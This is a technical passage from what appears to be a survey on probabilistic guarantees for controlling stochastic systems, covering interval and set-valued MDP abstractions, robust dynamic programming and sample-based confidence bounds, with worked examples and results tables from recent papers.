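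A policy that depends only on the current state may fail to meet a requirement even if it can randomise. Suppose a robot at its base can rest or attempt a delivery. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot then returns to base. Otherwise, it crashes. The robot must deliver at least once with probability 0.9 and crash with probability at most 0.1. It can meet both bounds exactly by attempting one delivery and then resting. But a policy that depends only on the current state must choose delivery with the same probability on every visit to the base. If that probability is 0, the robot never delivers. If it is positive, the robot keeps making trips and eventually crashes with probability 1.

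This difficulty does not arise for a single reach-avoid probability, which ignores everything after the first arrival at the goal. If the robot continues to operate afterwards, the designer has to add the missing information to the state before building the abstraction. A flag that records whether the robot has delivered at most doubles the number of states, while a step counter multiplies it by the length of the horizon. The planner must then look for one policy whose lower bound on success and upper bound on crashing both satisfy their thresholds.

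## Computed bounds for continuous systems

Game refinement and magnifying-lens abstraction both start from a finite set of concrete states. A car has no such set, because its position and heading can take infinitely many values. An abstraction of the car has to divide this space into finitely many regions, each containing infinitely many states that behave slightly differently. A designer who knows how the car moves and how the random disturbances are distributed can still compute bounds that enclose the true probability of success.

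### From a car to an interval MDP

The concrete model is now an equation, x′ = f(x, u, w), which gives the next state x′ in terms of the current state x, the control input u and a random disturbance w. The disturbance has the same known distribution at every step. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) use the example of a car in a 20-by-20-unit square. The state is the car's two coordinates and its heading. At each step, the controller chooses a speed of up to 3 units per step, forwards or backwards, and a steering input of up to 90 degrees, and noise adds a random error to the heading. The car must reach an area in one corner without entering an obstacle or leaving the square.

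The standard construction has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into regions. The car's coordinates are cut into 20 intervals each and its heading into 11, which gives 4,400 regions. A region counts as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal, and as forbidden if it touches a forbidden state.
2. Choose a finite set of control inputs as abstract actions. Seven steering inputs and five speeds give 35 actions.
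3. For each region, action and next region, find the lowest and highest probability of moving to the next region from any point in the first.
4. Use these pairs of numbers as the transition intervals of an interval MDP.

This car's abstraction could have up to 4,400 × 35 × 4,400 ≈ 678 million intervals, but most are zero because the car moves at most three units in one step.

The third step is easy to do by hand for a robot in a corridor. Suppose a region covers the positions from 0 to 0.2 metres. The command is to move 1 metre forward, and noise adds an error uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. A charging dock lies between 1 and 1.5 metres, with a staircase after it.

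| Next region | From 0 m | From 0.2 m | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 m | 0.5 | 0.3 | [0.3, 0.5] |
| 1 to 1.5 m (dock) | 0.5 | 0.5 | [0.5, 0.5] |
| 1.5 to 2 m (stairs) | 0 | 0.2 | [0, 0.2] |

Every starting point between 0 and 0.2 metres gives probabilities within these intervals. In general, finding the lowest and highest probabilities is an optimization problem over all points in the region. Riccardi and colleagues note that it can be solved efficiently when the noise is Gaussian, is added to the state and affects each coordinate independently.

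For more complicated dynamics, a common method, described in *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025), also divides the possible disturbances into pieces. For each piece, a program computes the set of states that the system can reach from a given region. If this set lies entirely inside a next region, the piece's probability counts towards both the lower and upper bounds for that next region. If the set only partly overlaps the next region, the probability counts towards the upper bound alone. Overestimating the reachable set makes the bounds wider, but they remain valid.

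### The best action against the worst distribution

The planner now needs an action that works well whichever probabilities within the intervals are the true ones. Let L(r, k) be the guaranteed probability of success from region r with k steps left. Goal regions, forbidden regions and k = 0 have the same values as in the reach-avoid recursion. Otherwise,

L(r, k) = max over actions a of min over distributions p of Σ p(y) · L(y, k − 1),

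where the sum runs over next regions y, and p can be any probability distribution that respects all the intervals for r and a. This recursion is called robust dynamic programming, or robust value iteration, and both PRISM and Storm can run it.

Consider an action with the following intervals:

| Next region | Value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | [0.5, 0.9] | 0.5 | 0.9 |
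| Crash | 0 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Another region | 0.5 | [0, 0.4] | 0.2 | 0 |

The worst-case calculation first assigns every region its lower bound, which uses 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4. The crash has the lowest value, so it receives as much as its interval allows, which is another 0.2. The other region has the next lowest value and receives the last 0.2. The worst-case value is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. In the best case, the full 0.4 goes to the goal, and the value is 0.9. A second action with a range from 0.65 to 0.7 would be the better choice for the planner, because its worst case is higher.

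The planner can compute two upper bounds. If it fixes its chosen policy and takes the best distribution at each step, it gets an upper bound on that policy's probability of success. If it also maximizes over actions, the bound applies to every policy that uses the listed actions. The second bound can show that none of these policies meets a threshold, but a policy that uses other inputs, such as a steering angle between two of the seven on the car's list, might still meet it.

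### Why the guarantee carries over

From every state in region r, the lifted policy succeeds with probability at least L(r, k), by the same induction as for the lower bound in the game. The induction applies because the construction considered every point in r, so its intervals contain the true probabilities of moving to each next region. The true average of the next values is therefore at least the minimum over all allowed distributions.

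The argument holds even if movements between regions lack the Markov property. The car may be near the left edge of a region on one visit and near the right edge on the next, so its true probabilities can differ between visits. The argument allows this because the worst-case distribution may also differ each time. Riccardi and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for an unbounded horizon, with an upper bound as well as a lower one.

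### Subtracting the error afterwards

An older approach builds an ordinary MDP and bounds the error separately. It selects one representative point in each region, uses the transition probabilities from that point for the whole region, and solves the resulting MDP. It then subtracts the error bound from the predicted probability of success. Gracia and Lahijanian cite a 2010 paper by Abate, Katoen, Lygeros and Prandini as an example. They note that its error bounds go to zero as the grid becomes finer, but are loose.

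Suppose the corridor robot has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and each region is 2 centimetres wide. A state can be up to 1 centimetre from the centre of its region, which changes the distribution over next positions by up to 0.013 in total variation. Over 20 steps, the error bound is about 0.27, so even if the probability of success in the MDP is 1, the guaranteed probability is only 0.73. To reduce the error bound to 0.01, the regions would have to be less than a millimetre wide, so a 10-metre corridor would need more than 13,000 regions instead of 500.

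The main weakness of this approach is that it subtracts the same amount everywhere. If every region the robot might enter next has value 1, its exact position makes no difference, and the robust recursion returns 1 because the expected value is 1 under any distribution over those regions. In an interval MDP, uncertainty about the next region lowers the guarantee only if the possible next regions have different values.

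### Distributions that no state produces

A weakness of interval MDPs is that the intervals can allow combinations of probabilities that no concrete state has, as in the example with the doors and pits. An example from Gracia and Lahijanian shows how much this can matter. The noise has five pieces, each with probability 0.2, and the next state is in one of six regions in a row. Piece 1 takes the system to region 1 or 2, piece 2 to region 2 or 3, and so on up to piece 5, which takes it to region 5 or 6.

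No piece is certain to lead to any one region, so every lower bound is 0. The upper bounds are 0.2 for regions 1 and 6, and 0.4 for the other four. These intervals allow probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the first three regions and 0 for the rest. No real state can produce this distribution, because piece 5 alone gives regions 5 and 6 a combined probability of at least 0.2.

If regions 1 to 3 have value 0 and regions 4 to 6 have value 1, pieces 1 and 2 always lead to value 0, pieces 4 and 5 always lead to value 1, and piece 3 may lead to either. The true probability of success is therefore between 0.4 and 0.6. But the intervals allow all the probability to fall in regions 1 to 3 or all of it in regions 4 to 6, so the interval MDP's guaranteed bounds are 0 and 1.

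Gracia and Lahijanian propose two remedies. A multi-interval MDP adds bounds on the probability of entering groups of regions, which may overlap. For example, it can require that regions 5 and 6 together receive at least 0.2. A set-valued MDP has no intervals. It keeps the known probability of each noise piece, together with the set of regions that the piece can lead to. Within each set, the worst case is simply the region with the lowest value, so the recursion becomes

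L(r, k) = max over actions a of Σ P(c) · min over y in Q(r, a, c) of L(y, k − 1),

where the sum runs over noise pieces c, and Q(r, a, c) is the set of regions that the system can reach from r under action a when the noise falls in c. These are the bounds for the six-region example:

| Abstract model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | 0 | 1 |
| With added bounds on the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
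| With added bounds on all five neighbouring pairs | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Set-valued MDP | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The overlapping pairs exclude more false distributions than the separate pairs but do not improve the bounds here. They still allow region 5 to receive 0.2 and regions 4 and 6 to receive nothing, because this satisfies the limits for both pairs that contain region 5. A further bound on regions 4, 5 and 6 together would rule this out, but the designer would have to know which group to add. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that with the same regions and noise pieces, a set-valued MDP always gives bounds at least as tight as a multi-interval MDP, whichever groups the designer adds.

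The set-valued recursion is also easier to compute. In a general multi-interval MDP, finding the worst distribution requires solving a linear program for each region and action in every round, and the time to solve each one grows with the cube of the number of possible next regions. In a set-valued MDP, it only requires finding the lowest value in each set.

### How much tighter the bounds are in practice

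Gracia and Lahijanian compared the models on two simulated vehicles and on a heating system with a fixed controller. They measured the gap between the lower and upper bounds, averaged over all regions that were neither goal nor forbidden. Each cell in this table gives the average gap and the time in minutes needed to solve the abstract model:

| System | Abstract states | Noise pieces | Interval MDP | Multi-interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
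|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 dimensions | 901 | 145 | 0.156 (0.6) | 0.099 (3.7) | 0.083 (0.7) |
| Vehicle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 (16.9) | 0.023 (56.7) | 0.020 (4.5) |
| Vehicle, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 (4.7) | 0.740 (347.8) | 0.558 (10.6) |
| Vehicle, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 (6.8) | no result in 360 | 0.260 (24.4) |
| Heating, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 (1.1) | 0.102 (110.2) | 0.021 (6.8) |

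The set-valued MDP had the smallest gap in every test. It was faster to solve than the interval MDP only on the finer grids for the two-dimensional vehicle. For the four rooms, it took about six times as long. It also used 0.54 gigabytes of memory for the four rooms, compared with 0.20 for the interval MDP, because the sets overlap more in higher dimensions. The multi-interval MDP gave looser bounds than the set-valued one and was much slower, so there is little reason to use it when the dynamics are known. Gracia and Lahijanian suggest that the multi-interval MDP may have advantages when the abstraction must be built from recorded data.

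The improvement could decide whether a system passes its check. For the three-dimensional vehicle with 101 noise pieces, the average lower bound on success over 100 randomly chosen regions was 0.479 with the interval MDP and 0.707 with the set-valued MDP. In 1,000 simulated runs from each region, the average success rates of the two policies were 0.880 and 0.909. Because the policies performed almost equally well, most of the difference between the guarantees came from how the models represent uncertainty. The set-valued MDP's bound was still about 0.2 below the success rate measured for its policy.

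### When a finer grid does not close the gap

Dividing the regions further does not always close a wide gap. In April 2026, Gracia and Lahijanian proved that for interval MDPs built from reachable sets, the gap need not vanish even in the limit. Tagorti and colleagues found that in finite models, splitting can loosen interval bounds.

The counterexample depends on dynamics that move nearby states further apart. In a simple version, a robot moves along a line, its position follows x′ = 2x + w, and the goal lies between 8 and 12 metres. The noise w is drawn uniformly from between −0.5 and 0.5 metres with probability 0.5, and otherwise uniformly from between 9.5 and 10.5 metres. From a position close to 0, the robot therefore reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5.

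If each region has width h, the states reachable from a region under any one piece of noise cover a stretch at least 2h wide. This stretch cannot fit inside a single region, so every lower bound is 0. It always overlaps at least two regions, so each piece of noise counts at least twice towards the upper bounds. The upper bounds for the goal regions therefore add up to at least 2 × 0.5 = 1, and so do those for the regions outside the goal. The intervals allow the robot to reach the goal with certainty or not at all, so the bounds on the probability of reaching it are 0 and 1. Halving h also halves the stretch, so the bounds do not change.

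Treating the whole goal as one region would fix this one-step example. Gracia and Lahijanian note that the same failure can then occur earlier in a run, among the regions the system has to pass through to reach the goal.

They also give a sufficient condition for the gap to vanish. For every region and action, the largest Wasserstein distance between two distributions that the abstract model allows must shrink to 0 as the grid becomes finer. In the example, the intervals allow the robot to end up close to 0 with certainty or close to 10 with certainty. These two distributions are about 10 metres apart on any grid, so the condition fails.

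A set-valued MDP meets the condition because the probability of each noise piece can move only within the range that the piece reaches. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the distance is at most (4K + 2)η, where K bounds how much the dynamics can stretch distances and η is half the diameter of the largest region. The noise pieces have to shrink along with the regions. For the robot, K is 2, so regions 1 centimetre wide give a distance of at most 5 centimetres. Even on a coarse grid, the set-valued MDP gives exactly 0.5 in this example, because each noise piece leads either only to goal regions or only to regions outside the goal.

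A small distance can still mean a large change in the probability of success, because a robot 1 centimetre outside the goal has not reached it. The theorem therefore assumes that the noise has a bounded density, so the system is unlikely to land very close to the edge of the goal or a forbidden set. It also assumes a finite horizon, which limits the total of the one-step errors. Under these assumptions, a loop that keeps refining a set-valued MDP eventually finds a policy within any chosen margin of the best one, but the theorem does not limit how many regions this will take.

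The older approach with a separate error bound also converges, although it may need a very fine grid. Interval MDPs converge too when their intervals run from the exact minimum to the exact maximum transition probability over each region, which researchers can compute for some systems with linear dynamics or added Gaussian noise. In one dimension, halving the width of the regions makes each exact interval about a quarter as wide and doubles the number of intervals, so the total uncertainty falls by about half.

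Gracia and Lahijanian tested the result on a heating system that had to bring a room to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps without leaving the range from 19 to 22. After eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 regions and 256 noise pieces, the largest gap in the set-valued MDP was below 0.02, while the gap in the interval MDP had not improved. In a second test, a cart had to reach a charging station within 60 steps, and had to dry off on a carpet first if it had driven through water. The interval MDP's lower and upper bounds stayed close to 0 and 1 over much of the area.

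Refining an interval MDP can still help. In the 2025 tests, a finer grid reduced the average gap for the two-dimensional vehicle by about two thirds. But the theorem shows that with this construction, the gap never becomes small for some systems, and a designer may not know in advance whether theirs is one of them.

### The number of dimensions

Convergence is of little use if the grid becomes too large to store. A grid with m intervals along each of n dimensions has mⁿ regions. The heating tests in *Beyond Interval MDPs* used 12 intervals per room, which gives 144 regions for two rooms, 1,728 for three and 20,736 for four. Ten rooms would need about 62 billion. The number of noise pieces also grew, from 17 for two rooms to 257 for four.

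One response is to stabilize the system before dividing it into regions, as in *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. A feedback controller pulls nearby states together, and the planner chooses an additional input v. For example, setting u = −1.5x + v turns x′ = 2x + u + w into x′ = 0.5x + v + w. Before accounting for noise, a region 10 centimetres wide now maps to an interval 5 centimetres wide instead of 20. This removes the stretching that caused the counterexample, so the system reaches fewer regions in each step.

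The feedback uses some of the available control. If u must stay between −3 and 3 and x between −1 and 1, the feedback term can reach 1.5 in magnitude, which leaves the range from −1.5 to 1.5 for v. Stabilization may allow a coarser grid, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which stabilization does not reduce.

Another response is to put a tracking controller beneath the planner so that the planner can ignore most of the dimensions. Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* for a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables for its position, velocity, attitude and rotation. A grid with only ten intervals per dimension would have a trillion regions.

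The tracking controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best inputs for a short period ahead and applies only the first. Every 2.5 seconds, the planner sends it one of 100 commands, each specifying a direction, a speed and how closely to follow them. The controller has to bring the quadcopter to rest, level and at a fixed height, by the end of each period, so ten of the 12 variables have the same values whenever the planner chooses a command. The planner therefore needs only a two-dimensional grid of horizontal positions. A 5-metre by 5-metre area has 2,500 grid squares, each 0.1 metres wide.

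The controller computes its inputs as if the quadcopter had started the period from the centre of its square, so that the lower bound holds throughout the square. Two flights from the same square with the same noise then receive the same inputs, so the distance between them is easy to bound. The planner shrinks the safe area and the target by this distance, and evaluates each landing position using the lowest value among neighbouring squares. Schmid and colleagues prove that the computed probability is then a lower bound on the real one.

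The method works only because the dynamics are linear and the noise affects only the horizontal position, so the controller can bring the other ten variables exactly to their required values. The quadcopter also has to stop every 2.5 seconds, which takes time and may lower its chance of reaching the target within the 100-second limit.

The tests covered five layouts of obstacles, with 100 simulated flights in each:

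| Layout | Computed lower bound | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| Letters ("eth+mit") | 0.720 | 0.59 |
| Zigzag | 0.003 | 0.44 |
| Balls | 0.000002 | 0.10 |
| Labyrinth | 0.003 | 0.40 |

In the last three layouts, the lower bound is valid but too low to be useful. The quadcopter has to fly through narrow gaps, and shrinking the safe area makes them even narrower. Schmid and colleagues note that a finer grid would reduce the difference. In the first two layouts, the computed lower bound is higher than the measured success rate. The theorem assumes exact transition probabilities, but the planner used estimates from 200 recorded flights for each command.

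Schmid and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to sampling error in both the estimates and the 100 test flights. Sampling error in the test flights cannot fully explain the discrepancy for the simple layout. If the true probability of success were 0.995, the chance of nine or more failures in 100 flights would be less than one in 100 million. The estimates are a more likely cause, especially because the planner picks the best of 100 commands in each square and so tends to favour commands whose recorded flights happened to go well. A bound based on samples needs an allowance for such errors and a stated confidence level, and this one has neither.

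### A set of acceptable policies

All the methods so far return a single policy, and changing any of its inputs invalidates the guarantee. However, the policy with the best guarantee may waste energy or time. Riccardi and colleagues instead compute a set of policies that share the same lower bound on the probability of success. Another controller can choose among them while the system runs to reduce this waste.

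Each abstract action now represents a small range of inputs instead of a single one. In the car example, an action allows any steering input within 0.2 of one central value and any speed within 0.4 of another. The transition intervals must cover every point in the region and every input in the range. The induction proof then works as before, because the true probabilities lie within the intervals whichever allowed input the controller picks. A guaranteed probability of at least 0.9 therefore holds for every policy that stays within the allowed inputs.

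This freedom widens the intervals. If the corridor robot may move any distance between 0.9 and 1.1 metres instead of exactly 1 metre, the probability of reaching the dock ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, and the probability of reaching the stairs from 0 to 0.3. If the dock has value 1, the stairs 0 and all other positions 0.5, the guaranteed probability of success falls from 0.65 to 0.55. The true worst case is 0.6, which occurs when the robot starts at 0.2 metres and moves 1.1 metres. The guarantee is 0.05 lower because it combines the lowest chance of reaching the dock with the highest chance of reaching the stairs, which no single choice of starting point and distance produces.

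Riccardi and colleagues use model predictive control to choose the inputs online. It uses a simplified model of the dynamics, so it may predict costs wrongly, and sometimes it finds no solution. Neither problem affects the guarantee, because the controller can apply any input from the allowed range. They report that this reduced costs compared with a standard interval MDP policy, with only a small loss in guaranteed probability. However, the allowed range is narrow, and in the car example each action covers only about 2% of the possible combinations of steering and speed.

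## Guarantees estimated from samples

The bounds for continuous systems hold only if the designer knows the probability distribution of the disturbances. But the designer may have only a record of past disturbances, such as wind gusts measured during test flights. Treating the observed frequencies as exact probabilities can make the computed bound too high, as probably happened with Schmid and colleagues' quadcopter. A sound method has to allow for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative.

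### Confidence and probability

The guarantee now has the form "with confidence c, the probability of success is at least p". The number p describes runs of the finished system, while c describes the method that produced p. If many engineers each collected their own data and applied the same method, on average at least a fraction c of them would get a correct bound.

Suppose a company installs the same controller in 1,000 robots, with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.9 at confidence 0.99. The guarantee was estimated from one set of data, so if the robots and their surroundings are alike, it holds for all of them or for none. The confidence of 0.99 therefore does not mean that about ten of the robots will fall short of 0.9.

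### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) turns a count of successes or failures into bounds on the true probability. Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the failure probability is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1% when q is about 0.0046 and lower for any higher q. The engineer can therefore state with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.46%. The same data give a bound of 0.30% at 95% confidence and 0.69% at 99.9%.

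If some trials fail, the upper bound is the value of q at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 1%. For ten failures in 1,000 trials, this is about 2%, twice the observed rate. An interval with both a lower and an upper bound splits the 1% chance of error between them, which raises the upper bound when no trials fail from 0.46% to 0.53%.

An abstract model has many transitions, and all their bounds have to be correct at once. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. This rule, called the union bound, holds even when the errors are related, so the same samples can be used for every transition.

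If the bounds on 10,000 transitions share a 1% chance of error, each can have only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. For a transition that never occurred in 1,000 trials, this raises the upper bound on its probability from 0.46% to about 1.4%. Running 3,000 trials lowers the bound to 0.46% again, so 10,000 times as many bounds need only three times as many trials per transition.

The union bound also keeps the guarantee valid when the planner chooses a policy after seeing the data. A planner tends to pick actions that succeeded in the tests more often than they normally would. For example, if 100 commands each succeed with probability 0.9 and each is tested 200 times, the best of them will typically succeed in about 95% of its tests. When all the intervals are correct at once, the robust recursion for interval MDPs gives a valid lower bound for any policy the planner picks.

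### Known dynamics and unknown noise

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* estimates the intervals with the scenario approach, a general theory of optimization with random constraints, where each noise sample acts as one constraint. For example, one can scale a copy of a region until it contains a chosen number of samples, and the theory then bounds the probability that the next sample will fall outside it. The noise may have any distribution, but the samples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the noise in operation. The rest of the dynamics must be linear and known.

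In the main test, a simulated drone had to fly through turbulence to a goal within 64 steps. Its six-variable state space was divided into 25,515 regions. The method started with 25 noise samples and doubled the number until the lower bound on the probability of success reached the threshold of 0.75, which took 3,200 samples. In 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size, the success rate stayed above the lower bound. When the planner treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, its predicted success rates were much higher than those in simulation.

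Overall confidence in the bound of 0.75 is hard to establish, because the experiment allowed a 1% chance of error for each transition and the model had between 9 and 24 million transitions. Many transitions share the same interval, because each action has the same target point in every region. But with only 100 different intervals, the union bound on the total chance of error reaches 1, which leaves no overall confidence. Dividing a total error of 1% among 24 million transitions would require a little over twice as many samples to get similar intervals.

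Doubling the number of samples until the plan passes also lowers confidence in the result, because each round gives an unsound plan another chance to pass. Going from 25 to 12,800 samples takes ten rounds, so if each round has a 1% chance of error, the total chance can reach 10%. The designer can keep the total to at most 1% by allowing only a 0.1% chance of error in each round.

A third difficulty is that the method sets a transition's probability to 0 if no sample landed in the region it leads to. Suppose the drone enters a forbidden region with probability 0.001 at each step. There is a 4% chance that none of 3,200 samples lands there, although the risk of entering the region over 64 steps is about 6%. The paper's formula would give an upper limit of about 0.42% for such a transition. Keeping that limit instead of replacing it with 0 would remove the problem but make the model larger.

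The target points can also be too restrictive, because every state in a region must be able to aim at the same one. Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis*, give an example in which the possible movements are offset from the grid by half a cell, so the abstract model has no actions. They let an action aim at any of several neighbouring target points, and the controller picks one it can reach from its actual state. The planner must then assume the worst of these targets. Their method also needs known dynamics and independent noise samples.

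### Partly unknown dynamics

*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) requires less knowledge of the dynamics. The next state is f(x, u) + w, where f may be nonlinear and unknown. The designer must be able to sample f without noise and must know a limit on how quickly its output changes with the state. The noise w must be independent from step to step and have the same distribution everywhere.

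The limit on f lets one sample cover a neighbourhood. Suppose that moving the starting state by 1 centimetre moves the next state by at most 2 centimetres. If an input takes a sampled state to a point 10 centimetres inside the target set, it also takes every state within 5 centimetres of the sampled state into the target set. An action is available in a region if such neighbourhoods cover it. This part of the argument has no statistical error.

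The method then computes the transition intervals from the noise samples. It counts the samples that would carry the entire target set into the next region for the lower bound, and those that would carry any part of it there for the upper bound. It applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to each count and a union bound over all the transitions.

These are the certified lower bounds on success from one starting state, with no time limit and an overall confidence of 0.95:

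| System | Clopper-Pearson, 1,000 samples | Clopper-Pearson, 10,000 samples | Scenario approach, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.343 | 0.761 | 0.732 |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.471 | 0.437 |
| Car parking | 0.016 | 0.572 | 0.490 |

The scenario approach gives a wider interval than Clopper-Pearson because it solves the same equations with a smaller permitted error, dividing the error for each side by the number of samples. If none of 1,000 samples lands in a region and the permitted error is 1%, the upper limit on the region's probability is 1.2% with the scenario approach and 0.53% with Clopper-Pearson.

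More noise samples narrow the statistical part of each interval, but not the part that comes from merging states. Larger target sets make more actions available but widen the intervals. When Nazeri and colleagues limited each target set to the size of a region, the bounds for the pendulum and the oscillator fell to 0 and the bound for the car fell to 0.224.

The 10,000 noise samples are only a small part of the data the method uses. For the car, it also evaluated the noise-free dynamics 7,203 times in each of 1,600 regions, about 11.5 million times in total. This is possible in a simulator but not on a real car, where the noise cannot be turned off. Nazeri and colleagues illustrate their policies with plotted runs instead of measured success rates, so it is unclear how far the bounds lie below the true probabilities.

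### Learning the whole transition from data

*Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) estimates the distribution over next states without separating the dynamics from the noise. Each sample consists of a state, a control input and the state that followed. A conditional mean embedding represents the distribution as a point in a space of functions. The method estimates this point for a new state by combining the recorded next states, with weights that depend on how similar their starting states are to the new one.

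The abstract model then allows every distribution over regions that lies within a distance ε of this estimate. The allowance ε has three parts:

- the error in learning the embedding from finite data
- the change in the estimate between the centre of a region and its other states
- the error from treating every next state as if it were at the centre of its region.

If ε is large enough, the true distribution is among those allowed, and the planner's worst-case calculation gives a valid lower bound.

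The test was to keep a temperature between 19 and 22 degrees for 15 steps, using 7,000 samples for each control input. The success rates come from 500 simulated runs from each starting state:

| Regions | Allowance for learning error | Average lower bound | Average success rate | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.991 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.300 | 0.992 | 1.9 |
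| 500 | 0.034 | 0.612 | 0.989 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.712 | 0.990 | 242 |

After four hours of computing for a system with a single state variable, the certified average was still almost 0.28 below the measured one. The reported experiments also include no confidence level for the allowance in the second column, so these lower bounds are guaranteed only if that allowance is large enough.

Gracia and Lahijanian do give an explicit formula for the learning error when the designer can take N samples from each of M chosen starting points. With confidence 1 − δ, the error is at most

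(σ_f / σ_l) · [Lη + √(1/N) + √(2 ln(M/δ) / N)].

Here η is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest starting point, and L limits how much the dynamics can stretch distances. The parameters σ_f and σ_l set the height and width of the similarity function, and their ratio in the experiment was 10. Even with only 100 starting points, 99% confidence and the Lη term left out, an error bound of 0.035 would require more than 2 million samples per starting point. The formula is probably very conservative, but without it the designer has to assume that a suitable error bound exists.

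The three routes give guarantees of different strength:

| Route and test | What the designer must know | Samples | Confidence | Certified lower bound | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach, drone | Linear dynamics | 3,200 of the noise | 0.99 per transition | 0.75 | Above the bound |
| Clopper-Pearson, car | Limit on how fast the dynamics change | 10,000 of the noise, 11.5 million of the dynamics | 0.95 overall | 0.572 | Not reported |
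| Mean embedding, temperature | Bound on the learning error | 7,000 per control input | None stated | 0.712 on average | 0.990 on average |

### Rare transitions

Some properties cannot be established from any fixed number of samples. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples can show that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1 in an MDP with finitely many states but unknown transition probabilities.

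The counterexample has three states. The system starts in the first and may move to the second. From there, it moves to the target with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays put. If ε is positive, it eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but if ε is 0, it can stay in the second state forever. The two cases produce identical data until a sample includes the move to the target.

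If the system always passes through the second state, seeing the move with 99% probability takes about 4.6 million samples when ε is one in a million and 4.6 billion when ε is one in a billion, even though the model has three states in both cases. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no number of samples calculated only from the model's size and the desired confidence is always enough. For the same reason, no one can check a proof that someone else supplies.

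The Clopper-Pearson interval handles this case correctly but doesn't resolve it. As long as no sample shows the move, the interval's lower bound is 0, so the guaranteed probability of reaching the target is also 0. For avoidance, the unseen move might lead to a crash. Because the interval's upper bound is above 0, in the worst case a crash is eventually certain on an unbounded horizon, as with the leaking state. The problem is much smaller on a finite horizon.

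If the designer knows a minimum for every non-zero transition probability, samples can show with a chosen confidence that a transition is impossible, instead of only giving an upper limit on its probability. Suppose each transition from a state has probability either 0 or at least 0.01. If a transition does not occur in 459 samples from that state, the designer can conclude with 99% confidence that it is impossible. Ruling out 10,000 transitions with a total error probability of at most 1% takes 1,375 samples for each.

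This knowledge cannot come from the same samples. One could plausibly have it for a network protocol whose program specifies the probabilities of its random choices. Having it for wind is much less plausible, because gusts stronger than any on record may be too rare to have been observed.

### Seeing the target reached

A known minimum positive transition probability, p_min, limits how many runs are needed to be likely to see one reach the target. If the target is at most D transitions away from every state, each run of D steps reaches it with probability at least p_min to the power D. For p_min = 0.1 and D = 3, this probability is at least 0.001, so 4,603 runs give at least a 99% chance of seeing one or more successes. For D = 6, the number rises to about 4.6 million.

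One successful run shows that the policy can reach the target, but half of all runs might still end in a trap. To prove that the policy reaches the target with probability 1, Akshay and colleagues use a ranking supermartingale, which is like the certificate of Žikelić and colleagues but has no condition for a forbidden region. Its value must fall by at least a fixed amount on average with each step from a state outside the target, so checking this requires the transition probabilities.

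Suppose the transition probabilities are estimated from samples, and let V(s) be the expected number of steps from state s to the target in the estimated model. In that model, V falls by exactly 1 on average at each step. Let B be the largest value of V and η the sum of the absolute errors in all the estimated probabilities. In the real system, V falls by at least 1 − Bη on average at each step, so it remains a valid certificate if Bη is below 1.

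This condition can be far too strict. Akshay and colleagues tested it on seven small models, whose transition probabilities they changed slightly to represent the real system. The condition held in four, but the certificate was valid in all seven. In a model with 100 states, a rare transition raised B to about 10,667. With η = 0.01, the formula could guarantee only that V would not rise by more than 105.7 per step, although V actually fell by at least 0.958.

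An engineer with only samples could not have known this, because computing the actual fall requires the true probabilities. The general guarantee applies only if the total error of the estimates is below (p_min / 2)^D / (2D). For p_min = 0.1, that is about 0.00002 when D is 3 and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ when D is 10. The engineer does not know D either, and can assume only that it is less than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether such accuracy is necessary, and they have not yet extended the method to reach-avoid requirements.

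### Choosing which questions to ask

A requirement may cover several kinds of failure, such as a collision, a fall and a loss of communication. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, study how to prove, with few queries, that every policy meets such a requirement. In each query, a model checker analyses a known MDP in full rather than sampling a transition. Given a weight for each kind of failure, it computes the highest weighted sum of failure probabilities that any policy can produce.

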